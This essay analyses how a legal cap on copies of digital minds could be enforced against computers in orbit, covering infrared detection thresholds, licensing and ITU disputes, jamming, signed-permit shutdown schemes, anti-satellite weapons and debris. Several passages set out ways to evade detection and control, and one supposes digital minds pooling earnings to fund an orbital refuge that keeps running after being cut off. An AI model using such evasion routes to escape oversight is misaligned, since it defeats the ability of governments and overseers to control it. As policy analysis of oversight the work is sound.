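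Detecting an object once is easier than tracking it. Lockheed Martin's *Space Fence Now Actively Monitors Orbital Debris as Small as a Marble* describes what the Space Fence radar can detect. NASA's *Radar Measurements* explains that measurements from the Haystack radar are used to estimate how much small debris there is, including pieces too small to track routinely. According to an older National Academies report, the smallest catalogued objects are about 10 centimetres in size in low orbit and about a metre in geostationary orbit, 36,000 km up.

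Coverage of the higher orbits is improving. The U.S. Space Force's *Visibility in space magnified* reports that an upgrade that entered full service in April 2026 more than tripled the sensitivity of telescopes in Hawaii. The first DARC radar is working in Western Australia, and the Space Force expects the last of the three sites, in Texas, to be ready in 2030.

These thresholds are low enough for trackers to detect almost any computer that could run a mind. A mind that used one kilowatt would need about five square metres of panels like Starlink's, and one that used only ten watts, the low end of Carlsmith's range, would still need a panel about 23 centimetres on each side. Trackers would probably know the satellite was there, though they might mistake it for something else.

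People could see a very large orbiting data centre with the naked eye. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) estimates, by scaling up from today's Starlink satellites, that one with 15 square kilometres of panels would shine at magnitude −5.5 to −7. It would be brighter than Venus and visible in daylight shortly before sunset.

### A gigawatt seen from 1 AU

Suppose instead that the computer orbits the Sun, 1 astronomical unit (AU) from the telescope. An AU is the average distance from the Earth to the Sun, about 150 million km. The computer uses one gigawatt of power, enough for a million minds at one kilowatt each, and gives it off as heat at 300 kelvins.

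For a source that radiates equally in all directions, the brightness S at the telescope is:

S = P × B / (4σT⁴d²)

P is the heat given off, d is the distance and σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant. B is the intensity that Planck's law gives for a perfectly black surface at temperature T and the chosen wavelength. Garrett uses a version of this formula for structures around other stars.

1. At 300 kelvins, σT⁴ is 459 watts per square metre, so a gigawatt needs about 2.2 million square metres of radiating surface.
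2. At a wavelength of 8 micrometres, B is 1.94 × 10⁻¹² watts per square metre per hertz per steradian (a unit of solid angle).
3. The distance is 1.496 × 10¹¹ metres, and its square is 2.24 × 10²².
4. S is therefore (10⁹ × 1.94 × 10⁻¹²) / (4 × 459 × 2.24 × 10²²), or 4.7 × 10⁻²⁹ watts per square metre per hertz.

Astronomers measure such faint signals in janskys. One jansky is 10⁻²⁶ watts per square metre per hertz. The computer's brightness is 4.7 millijanskys (4,700 microjanskys), and it ranges from 1.5 millijanskys at 6 micrometres to about 8 at 10 micrometres.

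NASA is building a telescope that covers this band. NEO Surveyor will look for asteroids that might hit the Earth, and will launch in September 2027 at the earliest, according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Next-Gen Near-Earth Asteroid Space Telescope Takes Shape*. *The Near-Earth Object Surveyor Mission* (Mainzer, Masiero and colleagues, 2023) specifies that it must detect sources as faint as 110 to 280 microjanskys between 6 and 10 micrometres, depending on how brightly the dust between the planets glows in that part of the sky. Each observation takes 180 seconds.

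A computer's brightness is proportional to its power and falls with the square of its distance from the observer. A 100-kilowatt computer is 10,000 times fainter than a one-gigawatt computer at the same distance, and moving either from 1 AU to 30 AU away, roughly the distance of Neptune, makes it 900 times fainter.

| Heat | Distance | Brightness at 8 micrometres | Compared with NEO Surveyor's required sensitivity |
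|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 1 AU | 4,700 microjanskys | 17 to 43 times brighter than necessary |
| 100 kW | 1 AU | 0.47 microjanskys | 230 to 600 times too faint |
| 1 GW | 30 AU | 5.2 microjanskys | 21 to 53 times too faint |
| 100 kW | 30 AU | 0.0005 microjanskys | more than 200,000 times too faint |

NEO Surveyor could detect a 100-kilowatt computer only within about 6 to 10 million km, or 16 to 25 times the distance to the Moon. From 1,000 km away, the computer would have a brightness of about 10,000 janskys, which is why infrared astronomers worry about orbital data centres.

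These figures are approximate. A flat radiator looks twice as bright as calculated when seen face-on and is almost invisible edge-on. A solar-powered computer would also be brighter than calculated, because its panels turn most of the sunlight they absorb into heat and radiate it. With a solar array like Starlink's, the satellite could give off up to seven times as much heat as its computer.

### What makes a distant computer harder to find

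A telescope can see much fainter objects if its operators know where to point it. *NEOSurvey 1* (2016) used the Spitzer space telescope to observe asteroids as faint as 7.2 microjanskys by staring at them for up to 10,000 seconds. The limit for NEOWISE, which scanned the sky at a similar wavelength, was 890 microjanskys. NEO Surveyor can also point at one spot for a long time. If its noise kept averaging out over longer exposures, it would need between 22 hours and six days to detect a computer radiating a gigawatt at 30 AU. It couldn't spend that long on every patch of sky, and its survey covers only directions between 45 and 120 degrees from the Sun and within 40 degrees of the plane of the Earth's orbit.

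Splitting the computer into small units helps hide it only if the units are far apart. Garrett notes that the brightness of a source too small to resolve depends on its total power, not its arrangement. One pixel of NEO Surveyor's detectors covers about 2,200 km at a distance of 1 AU, so ten thousand 100-kilowatt satellites within that width would look like a single gigawatt computer. If the operator scattered them around the Sun, each would be too faint for the telescope to detect separately, but the minds on them would have long delays in communicating with each other.

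An observer could use the area of a computer's solar panels to put an upper limit on its power, but a computer that ran on nuclear power wouldn't need panels. This matters most far from the Sun. At 30 AU, sunlight is 900 times weaker than at the Earth, so a gigawatt computer would need about 4,600 square kilometres of panels like Starlink's. A reactor would be far smaller, but it wouldn't hide the heat. If it turned a third of its energy into electricity, the reactor and computer together would give off three times as much heat as the computer alone.

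Colder radiators would make the computer fainter to a telescope like NEO Surveyor. At 100 kelvins, the gigawatt computer would be about 2,000 times fainter at 8 micrometres, but it would need 81 times as much radiating surface. It would still emit the same amount of energy at longer wavelengths, where a different telescope could look for it, and Garrett concludes that cold computers are large rather than faint.

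Near the Earth's distance from the Sun, an observer's hardest task may be telling a computer from an asteroid. Mainzer and colleagues give the typical temperature of nearby asteroids as 200 to 300 kelvins, about the same as a computer's radiators. A gigawatt computer there would give off as much heat as a dark asteroid almost a kilometre across. Astronomers have already found more than 90% of the nearby asteroids that size, so a new one would attract attention. A 100-kilowatt computer would give off as much heat as an asteroid ten metres across, and NEO Surveyor should find hundreds of thousands of new objects down to about that size. Farther out, temperature is a better clue. Sunlight warms a rock at 30 AU to only about 51 kelvins, so an object there at 300 kelvins would need its own source of heat.

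### Mistaken signals from other stars

Astronomers have already looked for the heat of technology much farther away, and natural sources can easily mislead them. According to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), one search picked out seven small stars with more infrared light than expected, which might have come from partly built swarms of solar collectors. In *Project Hephaistos* (2026), Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues examined two of these stars with the James Webb Space Telescope. In both cases, the extra light came from a distant galaxy almost directly behind the star. Images from the older telescope used in the search were too blurred to separate the galaxy from the star.

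Whole galaxies can be just as ambiguous. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V* (2026) looked for waste heat in 129 galaxies and found no galaxy whose light could be explained only by technology. According to the paper, infrared colours alone can't distinguish such heat from bursts of star formation or from gas around a giant black hole. Someone who found an odd warm spot in our own solar system could at least send a spacecraft to look.

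### Large populations and small ones

A large population of minds is harder to hide than a small one because it gives off more heat. If each mind used one kilowatt and they were all close together, the smallest population NEO Surveyor could detect would be between 23,000 and 59,000 at a distance of 1 AU, and between 21 and 53 million at 30 AU. A hidden population of 100 that doubled every year would pass the lower limit at 1 AU after about eight years, unless better chips reduced the power each mind needed.

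Outside observation would therefore work better for enforcing a generous cap than a strict one. Observers with a telescope would have a good chance of noticing a settlement at 1 AU that exceeded a cap of a million minds, but if the law allowed none, somebody could run a few hundred there for years without anyone noticing the heat.

Even very large populations of digital minds around other stars could escape detection. Garrett estimates that existing surveys of nearby stars could reveal cold computers that give off about 10²⁰ watts in total. At one kilowatt per mind, that would power 10¹⁷ minds, more than ten million times the number of people alive today.

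## Could a computer in space be controlled through its links to Earth?

Finding a computer in space doesn't stop its owner from running more copies of a mind than a cap allows. A government that can't reach the computer could still try to control its communications with the ground. This would hurt a company that sells its minds' work on Earth, because governments can refuse to license ground equipment, bar the company from their markets and block payments to it. It would have much less effect on an owner who only wanted the minds to keep running.

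### What passes between orbit and the ground

An operator sends commands to its satellites, and they send back telemetry, which is data on their position, power and temperature. The links also carry software, the files of digital minds and customers' requests up to the satellites, and the finished work back down. Customers' payments move between bank accounts on Earth and don't pass through the satellites.

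| What moves | What a state can do at home | How an operator might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Commands and telemetry | refuse a licence for the antennas, give orders to control room staff | use antennas and staff in another country |
| Software and stored minds | the same | send the files once, before the ban |
| Customers' work | refuse access to its market, ban the equipment | smuggled terminals, foreign resellers |
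| Payment | freeze accounts, forbid banks to deal with the operator | banks in countries that don't join in |

An antenna that transmits to a satellite normally needs a radio licence from the country where it stands. A satellite operator with a foreign licence also needs the FCC's permission to serve customers in the United States, and many other countries have similar rules. Governments could make a copy cap a condition of any of these permissions. Some governments, including India's, also require satellite traffic to pass through a ground station on their own soil, where officials can cut it off. Some operators advertise this control. The phone-satellite company AST SpaceMobile tells governments that they would keep "the kill switch", according to a headline in Space Intel Report's *ITU Radio Regulations Board*.

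Restricting the volume of traffic would achieve little, because text needs so little bandwidth. Gaalema and colleagues calculated a speed of 553 tokens a second for a language model. At about four bytes per token, a hundred minds each writing at that speed would need less than two megabits a second, which is less than it takes to stream one high-definition film. A single smuggled terminal could therefore carry all the text written on a satellite.

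Financial sanctions avoid that problem because they don't interfere with the link. American sanctions are especially powerful because so many international payments pass through American banks. But sanctions tend to delay space projects more than they stop them. Space Intel Report noted that in 2022 they made it hard for Russia to finance and buy parts for its Sphere satellite network. ITU's *Minutes of the 101st meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2026) describe an Iranian communications satellite delayed by the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and then international sanctions. The satellite launched in February 2026, and Iran asked for an 18-month extension of the deadline for using its frequencies.

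### Why the ITU can't switch off a satellite

The ITU, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, can't give orders to a satellite company, because its Radio Regulations are a treaty between governments. A company that wants international recognition for its frequencies has to ask a government to file for them, and that government, called the notifying administration, is accountable to the other members. Under Article 6 of the ITU's constitution, members must make the operators they authorise follow the rules. The ITU has no inspectors or police to enforce the rules if a government doesn't.

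The rules are fairly clear. ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services in the territory of the Islamic Republic* quotes Article 18 of the Radio Regulations, which forbids private companies from operating a transmitter without a government licence. Resolution 22 adds that a satellite terminal may transmit from a country only if that country has authorised it. The country must do what it can to stop unauthorised terminals, and the government that registered the satellite network with the ITU must cooperate "to the maximum extent" of its ability.

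The twelve members of the Radio Regulations Board hear disputes about these rules. The board has one real sanction, which is to delete a network's frequencies from the ITU's master register. ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026) records that the board deleted those of a Chinese network, BLMIT-1, after China ignored a request and two reminders to show that a satellite was still using them. But the board doesn't think it may suspend a working network for transmitting where it has no permission. Even after a deletion, the satellite would still work, and the operator would lose only its legal protection against interference.

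### The dispute over Starlink in Iran

Iran has never licensed Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and prohibits its use. According to Iran, smugglers bring in the terminals and users subscribe with foreign addresses. Iran took the matter to the board in March 2023. Its complaint was mainly about Norway, the notifying administration for the Starlink frequencies in question; the United States was an "associated" one.

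The board first asked Iran for evidence and reminded Norway of its obligations. By the next meeting, Iran had shown that a terminal inside the country could connect to the internet, and Norway hadn't answered the ITU's letter. According to de Selding, in *US, Norway duck issue of illicit Starlink use in Iran*, the US and Norway later replied that SpaceX had not authorised any use in Iran and that the users might be the Iranian government. At its meeting of 23–27 October 2023, the board still asked both countries to take immediate action to disable the terminals, and said that a ban in the customer's contract was not enough.

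SpaceX switched off the terminals that Iran had identified, but others kept working. The United States argued that it wasn't practical for an operator to check the location of every terminal. The board answered in March 2024 that users in Iran were seeing a warning message in English and Persian, so the system evidently could tell where they were. Iran also sent the board news reports of Starlink's disputes with African regulators. According to the satellite technology company Kratos, Iran argued that if SpaceX could switch off coverage of South Africa, it could also switch off coverage of Iran.

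In July 2025 the board said that Resolution 22 implied a duty to use any available means, which could include locating and remotely disabling terminals. Norway was unwilling to impose this duty on its operator unless the rules explicitly required it. That November, the board noted that Starlink had recently disabled more than 2,500 illegal terminals in one area.

In March 2026 the board found that Norway was breaking the rules. Norway had sent no reply, and the United States argued that the board was exceeding its mandate. The board also concluded that it had no authority to suspend Starlink's frequencies. At the meeting that ended on 3 July, Iran asked for a suspension again. Neither Norway nor the United States had replied, so the board repeated its requests. The board will raise the problem at the ITU's 2027 conference, where governments can change the rules. On 4 October Iran summoned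 Norway's ambassador to protest, according to Xinhua's *Iran summons Norwegian envoy over Oslo's inaction on Starlink's "unauthorized" operations* (2026).

Iran had a clear rule and a favourable ruling on its side, and the operator had the technical means to comply, but the terminals still worked after three and a half years. A country that wanted another state to enforce a copy cap on that state's satellites could easily end up in the same position. It would probably have a weaker case than Iran, since no treaty mentions copies of digital minds.

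The dispute was also about censorship. Iran's government restricts the internet, and many people outside Iran are glad that its citizens can get round the restrictions. The United States eased its own sanctions in 2022 to help Iranians communicate. For similar reasons, a state that regarded an orbital computer as a refuge for oppressed minds might ignore complaints about it, regardless of the rules.

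SpaceX's willingness to switch off terminals elsewhere suggests that commercial pressure works better than a ruling. An operator that hopes to sell subscriptions in a country has a reason to please that country's regulator. Iran had no legal Starlink market, so it lacked this leverage.

### Laser links and Starmind's licence

Radio law doesn't cover lasers, because the Radio Regulations define radio waves as having frequencies below 3,000 gigahertz. The infrared lasers that satellites commonly use have a frequency of roughly 193,000 gigahertz (a wavelength of about 1.55 micrometres). Regulators have had little need to share out these frequencies, because laser beams are so narrow that they rarely interfere with one another. ITU members agreed in 2002 that a future conference could extend the rules above 3,000 gigahertz, but none has done so.

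SpaceX's Starmind satellites would communicate mainly by laser. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* explains that SpaceX's FCC licence covers two radio bands, 18.8–19.3 gigahertz for signals to the ground and 28.6–29.1 gigahertz for signals to the satellites. SpaceX may use them only for backup and emergency tracking, telemetry and commands, not for customers' data. It can't claim protection from other operators' interference, and if its own signals cause documented harm, it must stop them at once and not resume until it has solved the problem.

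Customers' data would still have to travel by radio between the ground and the Starlink satellites that relay it, so a country that refused Starlink a licence would also shut out Starmind, at least legally. The FCC could use both Starlink's and Starmind's licences as leverage, but Starlink's matters more because customers depend on it.

An operator could avoid radio by sending data to the ground by laser. Clouds block laser beams, so it would need stations at several sites with clear skies. A beam from low orbit might light up a patch only tens of metres wide, so it would be very hard to intercept from outside that patch. But each station would be a building with a telescope on some country's territory, and that country could close it under ordinary law even though no radio licence was involved.

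A bigger problem might be a gap in the licensing law of the operator's home state. In the United States, a satellite with no radio might not need an FCC licence, so Congress would have to require a licence for the computer itself.

### Jamming

A government could also try to block the signal with a jammer, a transmitter that drowns it out. It could jam the downlink by overpowering the satellite's signal near the terminals on the ground, or jam the uplink by aiming interference at the satellite's receiver.

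Russia jammed Starlink in Ukraine in 2022. In March of that year, Elon Musk said that some terminals near the fighting had lost service for several hours at a time, and that a software update had bypassed the jamming. Russia has continued trying to jam the network but has not shut it down.

Iran's jamming in January 2026, during mass protests and a national internet shutdown, had a larger measured effect. Amir Rashidi, a digital-rights researcher at the Miaan Group, reported that about 30% of the data sent over Starlink was being lost, and as much as 80% in some places. People who help Iranians get online said that SpaceX responded with another software update and stopped charging users in the country. Losses of 80% would ruin a video call but might only slow down a digital accountant, whose software could resend each page until it arrived.

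International law gives neither side much help in these contests. The Radio Regulations prohibit harmful interference, but the board can't do much more about jamming than about illegal terminals. In 2026, Russia complained to the board that transmissions from Ukraine had been disrupting channels on the satellite Yamal 402 since January 2025. According to ITU records, the board urged Ukraine to follow the rules and asked both countries to cooperate.

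Jamming would be most useful for keeping an orbital computer's services out of a particular city or region, but it would be a poor way to cut off a whole constellation. The satellites move quickly across the sky, and if jammers blocked one ground station, lasers between satellites could carry the traffic to one above another station thousands of kilometres away. A country would have to jam stations in other countries too, or persuade the governments there to close them.

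### A business and a refuge

Most of these methods would work on a business. In the earlier example, a company with no cap on its digital accountants in orbit charged $10 an hour for work that cost it a little over $2. If governments closed more than three-quarters of its market, new satellites would no longer pay for themselves, and investors would stop funding them.

A satellite already in orbit could keep running if it lost its customers, whereas a data centre on the ground would still have to pay for electricity. Forethought expects power and daily operation to cost almost nothing in space, because sunlight is free and nobody makes repairs. The satellite's owner would therefore gain by selling whatever work it could still do, even at a very low price.

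An owner who wanted no customers would be even harder to influence. The owner could be a billionaire who wanted company, a religious movement, or a group of digital minds that had pooled their savings. Someone would have to pay for the hardware, but only once. At today's launch price and the central estimates used earlier, five years of computing costs about $100,000 per mind, so a refuge for 10,000 minds would cost about $1 billion. Sanctions could stop the purchase if governments learned its purpose in time.

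The minds might also earn the money for their hardware before anyone cut them off. A digital accountant that worked around the clock at $10 an hour would earn about $88,000 a year and pay for its five years of hardware in roughly fourteen months. A sales ban after that would end its income, but it could keep running on the hardware in space, though computing capacity there would shrink as chips failed.

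Cutting every link could make matters worse. The regulator would lose the reports showing how many instances were running. The operator could no longer obey an order to stop them or warn the satellites of approaching debris, which would endanger other people's spacecraft. The minds on board would lose contact with everyone they knew on Earth and couldn't ask anyone there for help if their owner had left them in misery. A government would do better to block payments and customers' work first, and keep the command link and a channel for inspectors open as long as the operator cooperated.

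Regulators could make a computer shut down when it loses its link to Earth, but they would have to arrange this before launch. The chips could require a new permit every month, signed with a regulator's secret key and sent from the ground. If the permits stopped arriving, the computer would save its minds to storage and shut down. An owner who cut contact with Earth could not keep the minds running after the last permit expired, unless someone had tampered with the chips. But a hostile country with a good jammer could also stop every mind in the fleet, and a regulator could do so by accident if it lost its key.

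## Could force be used against an orbital computer that defies the rules?

A government may switch off or bring down a satellite it has registered, but international law almost never allows it to attack another country's satellite, and running too many copies of a digital mind would not make an attack legal. Several militaries could destroy a computer in low orbit, but attacking a fleet of thousands with missiles would cost the attacker far more than the owner. It could also kill the digital minds that a cap was partly meant to protect.

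### What a state may do to its own satellite

The state of registry has jurisdiction and control over its satellite, so it could order the operator to stop the extra instances or steer the satellite into the atmosphere. If the operator refused, the police could take over the control room. If the operator had changed the codes and fled, the state could in principle shoot the satellite down. The international ban on force applies between states, so it doesn't stop a state from destroying its own property or that of its companies.

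The state would still owe other countries "due regard" for their activities in space, and it could owe them compensation if the wreckage hit something. The state's constitution might also entitle the computer's owner to compensation.

The state of registry could also ask another country to use force, which would be an unlawful attack without the registry state's consent. In the earlier example, State C had authority over a satellite but no practical way to control it, so it could invite a country with suitable weapons to destroy the satellite. Countries could give such consent in advance by joining a treaty on copy caps, though few governments would want to sign one with that term.

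### Would a broken cap justify an attack by another state?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another, and Article III of the Outer Space Treaty applies the Charter in space. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* notes that no state has ever fired a missile from Earth at another state's satellite, and that doing so would clearly be a use of force. The Charter allows force only in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it.

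A state may defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Starting a program is not an armed attack, however many copies are already running. If the minds on a satellite were flying attack drones or blowing up refineries by hacking them, the victim could defend itself, but it could do the same if a single instance were responsible. A government might also fear a digital population that could outgrow Earth's within a decade, but even lawyers who accept self-defence before an attack begins usually require the attack to be imminent, and a threat a decade away is not.

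The Security Council could declare a runaway population of digital minds a threat to peace and authorise force against it. But the United States and China can each veto this, and their companies own nearly all the planned satellites. The Council is more likely to act against a fleet owned by a small country without powerful allies.

A state can also respond to a broken rule with countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts that the law permits to make the offender comply. The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions in 2001. The injured state must first demand compliance, and its response must be proportionate and, where possible, reversible. It may not use force or violate fundamental human rights.

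A response would also require a broken rule, and no treaty today limits copies of digital minds. If states agreed on a cap and one of them cheated, the others could suspend its trade privileges, or perhaps jam its satellites' signals until the cheating stopped, but they still couldn't blow up the satellites.

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty forbids states to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, but it doesn't ban conventional weapons there. It doesn't clearly cover a nuclear missile launched from the ground that explodes in space without entering orbit. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits nuclear explosions in space, but China never joined it.

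Some people might want to attack an orbital computer because the minds on board were suffering terribly. Governments already disagree about whether a state may use force without Security Council approval to stop another state from massacring its own people. NATO did so in Kosovo in 1999, and Russia and China called it illegal. The case for force would be weaker for software that many people don't regard as a mind, and a missile could destroy the minds it was meant to rescue.

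The answer is different in wartime, because the laws of war allow attacks on military objectives. In *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026), CSIS asks whether states may increasingly regard commercial satellites as legitimate targets. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points to drone attacks on data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during the conflict between Iran, Israel and the United States. It wants governments to settle the wartime status of orbital data centres before companies launch them, and to treat purely civilian ones differently from those that help armies find targets. A satellite whose digital analysts worked for an army could be a lawful target even if it complied with a copy cap.

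### Which weapons could reach an orbital computer?

An anti-satellite weapon is any means built to damage, disable or destroy a satellite. The Secure World Foundation tracks 13 countries that are developing such capabilities. The United States, Russia and China have the largest arsenals, according to Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026).

**A missile launched from the ground** can carry a small homing vehicle into the satellite's path without putting the vehicle into orbit, and the speed of the collision destroys both. The same technology shoots down ballistic missiles, and the Federation of American Scientists says satellites are often easier targets because they follow predictable paths and don't release decoys. As a rule of thumb, a missile can reach an altitude of about half its range, so one with a range of 2,000 km can reach about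 1,000 km. SpaceX's licence for Starmind covers orbits up to 1,002 km. Almost no existing interceptor can reach geostationary orbit, 36,000 km up.

**Co-orbital craft** enter orbit and approach the target, as inspector satellites do, then ram it, grab it or fire at it. They can do this without leaving debris, but each attack requires separate manoeuvres. More countries now want "bodyguard" satellites to protect their own satellites, and the owner of an illegal fleet might want them too.

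Directed-energy weapons include lasers, which can blind a satellite's sensors, and powerful microwaves, which could burn out its electronics without breaking it apart. Forethought cites an American intelligence assessment that China is pursuing both kinds of weapon. Blinding an orbital computer's cameras would do little to stop its computing, but microwaves could be particularly effective against it because it is full of chips.

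**Nuclear weapons.** The Secure World Foundation's *U.S. Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) describes Program 437, a 1960s American system that could carry a 1.4-megaton warhead as high as 1,300 km and would probably have destroyed anything within eight kilometres. The radiation from such an explosion spreads much farther and can linger, damaging satellites of every country, including the attacker's. It could make a whole band of orbits unusable for ordinary electronics.

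Hacking may be more practical than any of these. In 2022 hackers disabled thousands of modems across Europe by breaking into part of Viasat's ground network. Forethought considers ground stations and control rooms the most vulnerable parts of orbital data centres too. An attacker who got into the control room could stop the instances without damaging the satellite. The Secure World Foundation reports that countries have used only non-destructive methods against satellites in current wars.

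### How long does the wreckage last?

Four countries have destroyed satellites with missiles, and in every case the satellite was their own.

| Date | Country and target | Altitude | Pieces tracked | How long they lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2007 | China, old weather satellite | 865 km | 3,536 | expected to last for decades |
| February 2008 | US, failed spy satellite | about 250 km | about 175 | less than two years |
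| March 2019 | India, military imaging satellite | about 300 km | 130 | more than three years |
| November 2021 | Russia, dead military satellite | about 470 km | more than 1,800 | about 67 left in February 2024 |

How long debris stays in orbit depends mostly on altitude, because the thin upper atmosphere drags low debris down much faster. The debris figures for China's test come from the Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024). Russia's test was much lower. U.S. Space Command's *Russian Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Test Creates Significant, Long-Lasting Space Debris* (2021) predicted that it would produce hundreds of thousands of smaller fragments in addition to the tracked pieces. The Secure World Foundation's *Russian Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) shows that about 96% of the tracked pieces were gone within 27 months, though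 Samson's *Russian Direct Ascent Anti-satellite Testing Fact Sheet* (2026) confirms that some remain.

Even a low-altitude anti-satellite test can leave debris in orbit longer than planned. Indian officials promised that the debris from their test would be gone within 45 days. But the collision threw some pieces above 1,000 km, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Indian Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024), and the last of them took more than three years to fall.

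Anti-satellite tests of all kinds have produced 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris, of which 2,773 are still in orbit. The catalogue leaves out the most dangerous debris, which is too small to track. NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2026) says that pieces about a millimetre across are the most likely to pierce a spacecraft in low orbit and end its mission.

Most of the satellites in SpaceX's layout for Starmind would fly above 600 km. If a government shot one down at 900 km, the debris would behave much more like that from China's anti-satellite test than that from Russia's, and could stay in orbit long after the dispute over the cap had ended.

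### The pledge not to test

In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. Canada, New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain, South Korea, Australia, Switzerland and France made similar promises that year, and the rest of the EU followed in 2023. Russia, China and India have not. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution calling on all states to make the promise. China and Russia were among the nine countries that voted against it, and India was among the nine that abstained.

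The promise covers only tests of the missiles, so a country that had made it could still argue that shooting down its own illegal computer was law enforcement. There is some precedent for this. The United States said it shot down its failing spy satellite in 2008 to protect people on the ground from toxic fuel, not to test a weapon.

Diplomats haven't made the promise binding. At a July session of UN talks on space security, some countries wanted a legal ban on destructive tests, while others thought it should also cover developing, deploying and using weapons. The Federation of American Scientists blames part of the deadlock on missile defence, because a limit on anti-satellite missiles could also restrict the interceptors that protect cities. Golden Dome, the American plan for a national missile shield, makes agreement harder because it includes space-based interceptors, which could also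 attack satellites. The federation proposes banning every test that creates debris, including tests by weapons already in orbit, and argues that governments would lose little because they can test their missiles without destroying anything.

### Ten satellites, ten thousand, a million

Forethought estimates that an anti-satellite weapon costs tens of millions of dollars and a replacement satellite a few million. If an interceptor costs $30 million and always hits, and a satellite costs $3 million, the attacker spends ten dollars for every dollar of damage.

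That ratio may be too favourable to the owner. Forethought estimates that the chips in one orbital data centre satellite cost about $9 million, which would raise the total to $12 million and cut the ratio to two and a half.

Speed is also a problem. Soviet documents from the end of the Cold War describe a planned missile, launched from fighter aircraft, that was supposed to destroy at least 24 satellites in 36 hours. The last column of the table assumes that an attacker keeps up that rate indefinitely.

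| Size of fleet | Cost of interceptors | Cost of satellites at $3 million | Cost of satellites at $12 million | Time to destroy the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $300 million | $30 million | $120 million | 15 hours |
| 10,000 | $300 billion | $30 billion | $120 billion | 1.7 years |
| 1,000,000 | $30 trillion | $3 trillion | $12 trillion | 171 years |

A great power could easily afford to destroy ten satellites, but destroying a million would cost about as much as the American economy produces in a year. The attacker might not have to destroy them all. If the law allowed 8,300 satellites and a company had launched 10,000, shooting down 1,700 would bring it back within the limit, at a cost of $51 billion.

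The company could also launch replacements. Under the current ceiling on Starship flights, it could add about 7,250 satellites a year, while an attacker working at the Soviet rate would destroy only about 5,840. Gupta and Reddie (2023), in *Proliferate, Don't Obliterate*, argue that fast launches will make anti-satellite weapons increasingly marginal, because an attacker has little reason to spend millions on a weapon that works only once if the owner can replace the satellite in days. The American military is paying for systems that could put a satellite in orbit within 24 hours of an order.

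This argument is strongest in a war between great powers, each of which controls its own launch sites. A company that has broken a copy cap needs some government to let it launch. If the launching countries all refuse, the company can't replace any satellite it loses, but those countries could then wait for the fleet to wear out instead of attacking it.

Force therefore looks most practical against a small fleet, such as the earlier example of a refuge for 10,000 minds, which would need 83 of SpaceX's AI1 satellites. A determined government could afford interceptors for all of them, which would cost about $2.5 billion, some two and a half times as much as building the refuge. The debris would be much harder to accept. An AI1 would weigh about as much as the satellite that Russia destroyed in 2021. If each of the 83 broke into as many pieces as that satellite did, they would create about 150,000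 new pieces large enough to track, three times the number of objects that tracking networks follow today.

### Debris as a weapon against a whole shell

An attacker who didn't care about debris, or who wanted it, would have the cost advantage because they would not have to pay for a missile per satellite. Forethought warns that a reckless actor could threaten to release debris into an orbital shell, a band of altitude where many satellites fly, endangering all of them at once.

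Wreckage can also multiply by itself. A collision creates fragments, which cause more collisions, and beyond a certain density the process keeps going even if nobody launches anything else. Engineers call this Kessler syndrome. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a rough research note by Fin Moorhouse, starts with a simple model of it:

dN/dt = L − λN + βN²

N is the number of objects in low orbit and L is the number launched each year. The constant λ is the share that falls out of orbit or is removed each year. The last term represents new fragments from collisions, and it grows with the square of N because twice as many objects have four times as many chances to collide.

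Moorhouse takes λ = 0.05 and β = 0.000001 from earlier research. Once the number of objects, N, passes λ/β, or 50,000, collisions create fragments faster than objects disappear, and N rises even with no launches. With 3,000 launches a year, N grows in the model from 20,000 to more than 200,000 after 35 years. If operators removed 12% of objects a year instead of 5%, N would level off at about 35,000.

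A million satellites would be 20 times the tipping point, but the model treats all objects alike, although working satellites can dodge. SpaceX's satellites make more than 300,000 avoidance manoeuvres a year, and Forethought found no confirmed case of debris disabling one in about 27,000 satellite-years of operation. A satellite crippled by a missile or a microwave weapon could no longer dodge, so attacking a large constellation would weaken its orbit's main protection against collisions.

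An owner who expected an attack could turn this danger into a threat by warning that the satellites would start colliding with one another if the attack came. Ten thousand AI1 satellites would weigh 20,000 tons, more than the 15,000 tons of man-made objects now in orbit. Nobody could be sure the owner was bluffing, and every country with satellites in low orbit would have a reason to urge restraint.

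### Could debris close off space altogether?

Moorhouse mainly wanted to know whether debris could stop rockets from leaving Earth. If it could, someone might settle space first and then block everyone else from following. That would matter for a copy cap because nobody could send inspectors, or anything else, after a population that had already left.

He estimated the danger to a rocket from what happens to satellites. A satellite that can't manoeuvre and presents one square metre to the debris would now suffer a fatal hit about once every 1,000 to 10,000 years. This works out at roughly 10⁻¹¹ fatal hits per square metre per second. A rocket presents about 100 square metres and needs about 500 seconds to cross the crowded part of low orbit:

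10⁻¹¹ × 100 × 500 = 5 × 10⁻⁷

So debris would destroy only about one rocket in two million, because a rocket passes through the debris in minutes, while a satellite stays in orbit for years.

He then considered a pessimistic version of Kessler syndrome, in which people have launched 50 times as much material as he first assumed and collisions have ground the satellites into pieces between a millimetre and a centimetre across, the most dangerous size. The danger would be 500,000 times greater than today, and a rocket would suffer 0.25 fatal hits on average. Its chance of getting through would be e⁻⁰·²⁵, or 78%, so each success would take an average of about 1.28 launches and cost at least 28% more.

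| Situation | Fatal hits per satellite per year | Fatal hits per launch |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.0000005 |
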